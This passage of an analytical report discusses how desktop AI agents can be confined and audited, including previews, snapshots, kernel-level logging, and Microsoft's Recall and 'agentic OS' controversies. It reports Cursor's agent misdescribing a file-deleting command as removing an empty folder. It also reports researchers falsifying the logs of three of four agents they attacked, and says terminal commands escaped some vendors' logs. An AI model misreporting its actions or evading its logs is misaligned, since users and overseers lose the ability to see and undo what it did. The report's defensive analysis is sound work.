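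A snapshot can restore overwritten files as well as deleted ones, which the trash can't do. Some file systems, such as Btrfs on Linux, can record the state of a folder tree almost instantly, because they copy nothing at first and keep the old data whenever something changes. A desktop could take a snapshot before each agent task and offer a button to restore it.

Snapshots have drawbacks. Deleted files keep taking up space until the snapshot expires, so an agent asked to free up the disk would appear to have failed. Going back to an old snapshot also discards good work done since, unless the user restores files one at a time. The owner of a deleted lease may not look for it for two years, and few people keep snapshots that long. Timeshift, a popular snapshot tool for Linux, leaves out home folders by default, so it protects the system but not the user's documents. A snapshot on the same disk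 also doesn't replace a backup somewhere the agent can't reach.

Another approach is to let the agent work on a copy. Holmwood explains that one of the experimental micro-VMs in Microsoft's June code does this. It copies the permitted folders to a temporary area and runs the program there. It copies the writable files back if the program finishes, even with an error, but not if it crashes or times out. Nobody reviews the changes first, but a desktop could show them to the user before touching the real folder.

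For a tidy-up, such a preview might read "move 312 files, put 14 in the trash". The user could skip the 312 and look through the 14, which would include the lease. Microsoft similarly says in its principles that users should be able to review an agent's steps, approve the plan and monitor the work. The desktop would have to compile the preview from the actual file operations and then carry out exactly those. A summary written by the model is not good enough because it can be wrong, as when Cursor's agent mistakenly described its command as removing an empty folder.

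An agent can't preview a whole repair, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Thota's LUMOS prototype for Windows handles this by having the model choose one action at a time and observe the result before choosing the next. It asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting data or sending an email. This would produce far fewer prompts than asking about every action, but Thota has so far only proposed tests of the design, not reported results. The list of risky actions also has to be right, since replacing a file with another of the same name destroys data without looking like a deletion.

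### Audit logs and actions nobody can undo

To undo a mistake, people need to know what the agent did. Microsoft's principles call for a log that reveals any tampering. Microsoft's gateway for agent connectors records calls, but commands typed in a terminal don't go through it. Cursor's log of deleted files also missed files deleted by terminal commands.

The logs of current agents are also easy to falsify. Pirch and colleagues altered them in three of the four agents they attacked. They recommend keeping logs in storage that only the agent's runtime can write to, and where nobody can change earlier entries. A desktop might do better by monitoring agents from the Linux kernel, as the researchers did in their tests. They used eBPF, a kernel facility for observing system events, to record file changes and network connections regardless of which tool the agent used. They had to follow every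 program the agent started, including those in containers, to avoid missing some of the damage.

A log of where each file was and where it went would let a desktop undo a bad tidy-up one move at a time, without restoring a whole snapshot. The log would also be a detailed history of someone's files and activity, which some KDE users did not want on their computers. Recording only names and locations, and deleting entries after a few months, would reduce that problem but leave less evidence when someone discovers a loss late.

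Snapshots and logs cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a payslip. These actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a desktop agent taking 50 actions a day would take about three irreversible actions a week. A person can read three prompts a week properly if each one shows the exact recipient, text and attachments.

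The desktop would have to recognise these actions reliably, which is difficult if the agent works by clicking, because a click on "Send" looks to the system like any other click. A mail program could hold each outgoing message for half a minute so that the user can cancel it, but this helps only if the user is watching the screen. If the agent is working unattended, the message needs to wait until the user returns and approves it.

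## How Windows users and Microsoft responded to each other, 2024 to 2026

Confinement and consent settings protect people only if the vendor keeps those settings in place. Some Windows users doubted that Microsoft would, largely because of Recall, a feature it had announced in May 2024, before building any of the agent protections described above.

### Recall

Recall was the main attraction of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a chip for running AI models locally. It saved an image of the screen every few seconds and used text recognition so that the owner could search the images for a recipe or a message seen weeks earlier. Microsoft said the images would stay on the computer, and it planned to turn Recall on by default.

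Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text it recognised in screenshots in an unencrypted database in the user's folder. Any program running under the user's account could copy that file, and one researcher published a tool that did so. The screenshots stayed on the computer, but malware could collect months of a user's reading and typing in seconds.

Within weeks, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, encrypted the database, and required a face, fingerprint or PIN check before anyone could open the history. It also postponed the general release, which came in April 2025, and let owners remove Recall altogether. A filter is supposed to stop Recall from saving passwords and card numbers. When Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested the filter in December 2024, Recall skipped the payment pages of two online shops but saved a card number typed into Notepad. His test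 was too small to show how often the filter fails.

Users' objections led Microsoft to change how Recall worked, including its default setting, which many people never touch. Users also remained suspicious of Microsoft's later promises, because it had presented the first version as private too. Signal blocked Recall in 2025 despite the redesign.

### "Evolving into an agentic OS"

Microsoft published its plans for agents before the best-known argument about them began. On 16 October 2025, two days after regular support for Windows 10 ended, Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) described a version of Windows that could act on the user's behalf. The experimental features would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions. Many owners of older PCs were then deciding whether to move to Windows 11, and these agents were part of Microsoft's offer to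 them.

On 10 November Pavan Davuluri, who leads Windows, advertised Microsoft's Ignite conference on X. He wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS" that would connect devices, cloud and AI, and added, "We can't wait to show you!" (TechRepublic, *Windows President Responds to AI Critics*, 2025).

When Windows president Davuluri posted that Windows was becoming an agentic OS, the overwhelming majority of replies were negative, according to TechSpot. It quotes a software developer who told him that ordinary users "chat with ChatGPT and that's about it". Windows Central's *Windows president says platform is "evolving into an agentic OS"* (2025) put one reply in its headline, "Straight up, nobody wants this". Windows Latest's *Windows is turning into an Agentic OS* (2025) reports that Davuluri locked the replies after the post had more than 700,000 views.

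Some users wanted no AI in Windows at all. Others, as ITPro's *Microsoft's Windows chief wants to turn the operating system into an agentic* emphasises, wanted Microsoft to improve basics such as reliability and performance. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Windows boss posts lackluster response to ‘agentic OS’ backlash* adds that many complained of a fragmented interface and of default settings that got in developers' way. Microsoft could satisfy only the users with these practical complaints without giving up its plans, because they might accept agents in a Windows that worked well.

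The replies can't show how many Windows users felt either way. Davuluri says Windows has more than a billion users, so even if every view had come from a different user, fewer than 0.07% of them would have seen the post.

Microsoft also had defenders. *Much AI About Nothing*, an article on the Windows news site Thurrott.com, called the reaction "knee-jerk" because the agent features were opt-in. Tom's Hardware's *Top Microsoft exec's boast about Windows evolving into an agentic OS* pointed out that the Ignite session seemed to be for companies that wanted such features, and did not expect users to leave Windows in large numbers as long as Microsoft didn't force the features on everyone else.

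Making the agents opt-in doesn't address the objection to how Microsoft was using its engineers' time, since the file manager would be slow whether or not users turned the agents on. And after Recall, users had some reason to ask whether the agents would stay opt-in after the preview.

### The acknowledgement

The following weekend Davuluri replied to Gergely Orosz, a writer popular with software engineers, who saw no reason for developers to consider Windows. "We know we have work to do on the experience," Davuluri wrote, as quoted in The Stack's *We have work to do admits Windows president after agentic fury*. Davuluri gave inconsistent dialogs and the experience of expert users as examples, and said the reason for the work was that Microsoft wanted developers to choose Windows.

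Tom's Hardware considered this lacklustre. The passage accepts the complaints about quality but offers nothing to people who objected to agents. TweakTown's *After 'Agentic OS' backlash, Microsoft says it wants developers to choose Windows* correctly assumed that the push into AI would continue. On 17 November, a week after the "agentic OS" post, Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced that Insiders could start using Copilot Actions, an agent that works directly on local files. The connectors for files and settings followed at Ignite the next day.

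Copilot's poor performance that month did little to win over sceptics. In one Microsoft promotional video, a presenter asked how to make the on-screen text larger, and Copilot recommended a display scale of 150%, which was already the setting. When Antonio Di Benedetto of The Verge tried questions from Microsoft's advertisements, Copilot often gave wrong or unhelpful answers, including the wrong model name for a microphone in a picture.

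Both cases involved advice rather than actions, and they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026 because models have improved a great deal since. But they help explain the reaction, since Microsoft was proposing to let an assistant act on people's computers while its own video showed the assistant misreading a settings page.

### Fewer buttons in small apps

Microsoft made its main concession on 20 March 2026, when Davuluri announced seven immediate changes, six of them unrelated to AI, in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter to Insiders. Users would be able to move the taskbar to the top or sides of the screen again, pause updates for longer, and shut down without installing them. File Explorer would open faster, and widgets would be quieter. The other two of these six changes concerned the testing programme and its feedback app.

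The seventh change was to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points" (buttons or menu items that open Copilot), starting with the built-in apps Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Removing an entry point makes an app less cluttered but doesn't necessarily remove the feature behind it, and Microsoft would decide which ones were unnecessary. Davuluri promised "transparency, choice and control" in how AI would come to Windows. The letter did not mention agents.

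In Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report of 31 July, Davuluri wrote that Insiders had been receiving many of the improvements for months and that other Windows 11 users would start to get them in the autumn. These included the movable taskbar, longer pauses for updates, and simpler AI in the built-in apps. Microsoft planned further work on setup, memory use, family controls and voice.

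### The agent platform continued

The same July list includes Microsoft Execution Containers, the system for confining agents, as progress on quality. Microsoft had presented them on 2 June at Build, its developer conference. Foley's *Build 2026* (2026) describes the previous year's conference as heavily focused on agents and this one as almost entirely so. Microsoft's own *Build 2026* (2026) describes Windows as a "trusted platform for development" on which programmers can choose between local and cloud tools. Seven months after Davuluri's term "agentic OS" caused the trouble in November, Microsoft was still building what the term described.

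Davuluri explained the approach in an interview for GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), published on 10 September. He said Windows would keep serving people and add "agentic workloads". The team was working first on low-level parts of the system, such as identity, security and monitoring what agents do, and would turn to the visible interface later. GeekWire expects the changes to reach the file system and PowerShell, Windows's main command-line tool. It concludes that Davuluri had changed "how he talks about where Windows is going" without completely reversing his position.

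Building the limits before the agent is safer, but ordinary users were much less likely to notice that work. A Copilot button in Notepad annoys people when they open the app, whereas hardly anyone at home would notice that Windows could now give an agent its own identity.

On 25 September Microsoft released a new Copilot desktop app. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features*, reports that it combined the chat assistant with coding tools and agents. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, calls this a strategic reset that puts a single assistant at the centre of Microsoft's AI plans. On this reading, Microsoft took Copilot out of Photos and Notepad partly for its own reasons, because it wanted people to use one capable assistant instead of several weak ones.

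### Copilot gets access to files

On 7 October Microsoft publicly returned to the plan Davuluri's post had announced eleven months earlier, under a different name. It now called Windows the home of "hybrid intelligence", meaning AI that runs partly on the PC and partly in the cloud. Its post "Building Windows for hybrid intelligence" states that Copilot will be able to use information from the PC and take actions "with your permission".

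*Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) describes what Copilot can do on Copilot+ PCs. Copilot can read files and recent activity, so a user can ask about a draft report without pasting it in. It can also organise files, run diagnostics, troubleshoot faults and write programs, which then run inside an execution container. In Autopilot mode, the app can use the same abilities while staying active in the background. Canonical has sketched similar tasks for Ubuntu in 2028.

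Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, reports that at the launch event Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, gave the example of someone preparing a tax return. Copilot would gather the necessary files from around the laptop without using the cloud. This is a good use for an agent because the work is tedious and reading files doesn't change them, but it requires access to some of the most sensitive documents a person owns.

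Processing requests on the PC would address much of the privacy objection, but Copilot will send harder requests to the cloud. In *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, Bowden (2026) describes features that switch between the two dynamically. Copilot might find a tax form locally but send a question about its meaning, along with some of the form's contents, to a remote model. Users who care where their data is processed need Copilot to notify them before it sends anything.

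How users grant Copilot permission matters just as much. They could approve everything at once, each folder separately, or each action before it happens. The Agent Workspace preview has a single choice for all six folders, which would be too broad for someone who only wants help with a tax return. A container that limits the programs Copilot writes doesn't necessarily limit what Copilot itself does when it reorganises a folder.

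Microsoft announced a less ambitious change on the same day and released it to Insiders immediately. Windows Search can now carry out thousands of short commands, such as "turn on Bluetooth", instead of returning a list of links. Chen writes that Microsoft has not explained how it will handle misread requests, but a wrongly changed setting is usually easy to change back. The search change may be the most useful part of the announcement for many people.

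The Copilot features had no firm release date. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, reports that Microsoft promised them "in the coming months", and Chen adds that timing will vary by device and country. Microsoft ran the October demonstrations itself, so they can't establish how often Copilot would pick the wrong tax form or misfile a lease on users' computers.

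### Usage and migration figures

Microsoft's published figures show that AI PCs are common, but not necessarily that users have embraced them. According to Millward, Davuluri said in October that over 40% of laptops built for business are Copilot+ PCs, and that this amounts to tens of millions of machines a year. A month earlier, GeekWire had written that the attempt to make Copilot+ a distinct category "fizzled". These claims can both be true because once manufacturers put the required chip in their ordinary business laptops, companies buy Copilot+ PCs whether or not they care about AI, and the employees who use them seldom choose them.

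Davuluri also said that Windows PCs run more than 2 trillion local inferences a month for search, images, video calls and other purposes. An inference is one run of a model, and some features run a model constantly. If blurring the background of a video call takes one inference per frame, at 30 frames per second, an hour's call needs 108,000 inferences. About 18.5 million people each making one hour of calls a month would then account for all 2 trillion, without anyone asking an agent to do anything.

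Figures about people leaving Windows are also hard to interpret. The developers of Zorin OS, a Linux distribution designed to feel familiar to Windows users, reported a million downloads in just over a month after releasing version 18 in October 2025, more than three-quarters of them from Windows computers. But one person can download a system several times, or try it briefly and return to Windows. Zorin also released that version on the day regular support for Windows 10 ended, when many people had PCs that could not run Windows 11. Some of them may also have disliked Copilot, but a download count doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

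A useful measure of usage would be the share of Copilot+ owners who let Copilot work on their files and still allow it three months later. For migration, it would help to ask people who have stopped using Windows, including those who moved to a Mac, why they left. Without such figures, the claim that "nobody wants this" and Microsoft's trillions of inferences are both weak evidence about the demand for agents.

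### Whether users changed the product or its presentation

Depending on which complaint one follows, users either forced Microsoft to change Windows during these two years or only got it to stop saying "agentic OS".

| What users objected to | What Microsoft did | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on by default, with an unencrypted history | Made it opt-in, encrypted and removable | Recall itself |
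| Copilot buttons in small apps | Promised fewer, starting with four apps | Copilot as one central app |
| Forced updates and a slow File Explorer | Tested longer pauses and a faster File Explorer | Automatic updates by default |
| The phrase "agentic OS" | Replaced it with "hybrid intelligence" | Most of what the phrase described |
| Agents that act on files and settings | Added confinement and promised to ask permission | The plan to release them |

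The changes in the first three rows went beyond presentation, because being able to postpone a restart or leave Recall off changes how a person's computer works. For agents, the view that only the presentation changed is largely right. Microsoft gave testers an agent for local files in November 2025, previewed its containers in June, and announced much broader access for Copilot in October. There is no sign in these dates that the reaction slowed the work down.

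The protections are also weak evidence that the November reaction changed the product. Copilot Actions reached testers inside a restricted workspace only a week after Davuluri's post, so Microsoft must have designed that workspace earlier. The dispute over Recall may have influenced the design, since critics had recently faulted Microsoft for announcing a sensitive feature without adequate limits. Business customers probably influenced it too, because they need to know which agent did what on their machines.

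*Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows*, another Thurrott.com article, argues that the work on agents led to the 2026 fixes to Windows, which would mean that complaints mattered less than they appear to have. This is plausible, because a local model needs a lot of memory and Microsoft benefits if Windows uses less of it. An agent that runs for hours also needs a system that doesn't restart for an update halfway through. Microsoft needs developers to build agents on Windows too, and they were among the loudest critics. But a movable taskbar doesn't help an agent. Davuluri called it one of users' top requests, and Microsoft probably wouldn't have restored it in 2026 if nobody had complained.

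Users seem to have had the most influence when they objected to something specific that Microsoft could easily give up, such as a default setting or a button in Photos. They had much less influence over the agent platform, which Microsoft considers central to the future of Windows. People who wanted no agents were allowed to leave them off, but the Recall episode suggests that they will have to check whether each new feature gives them that choice.
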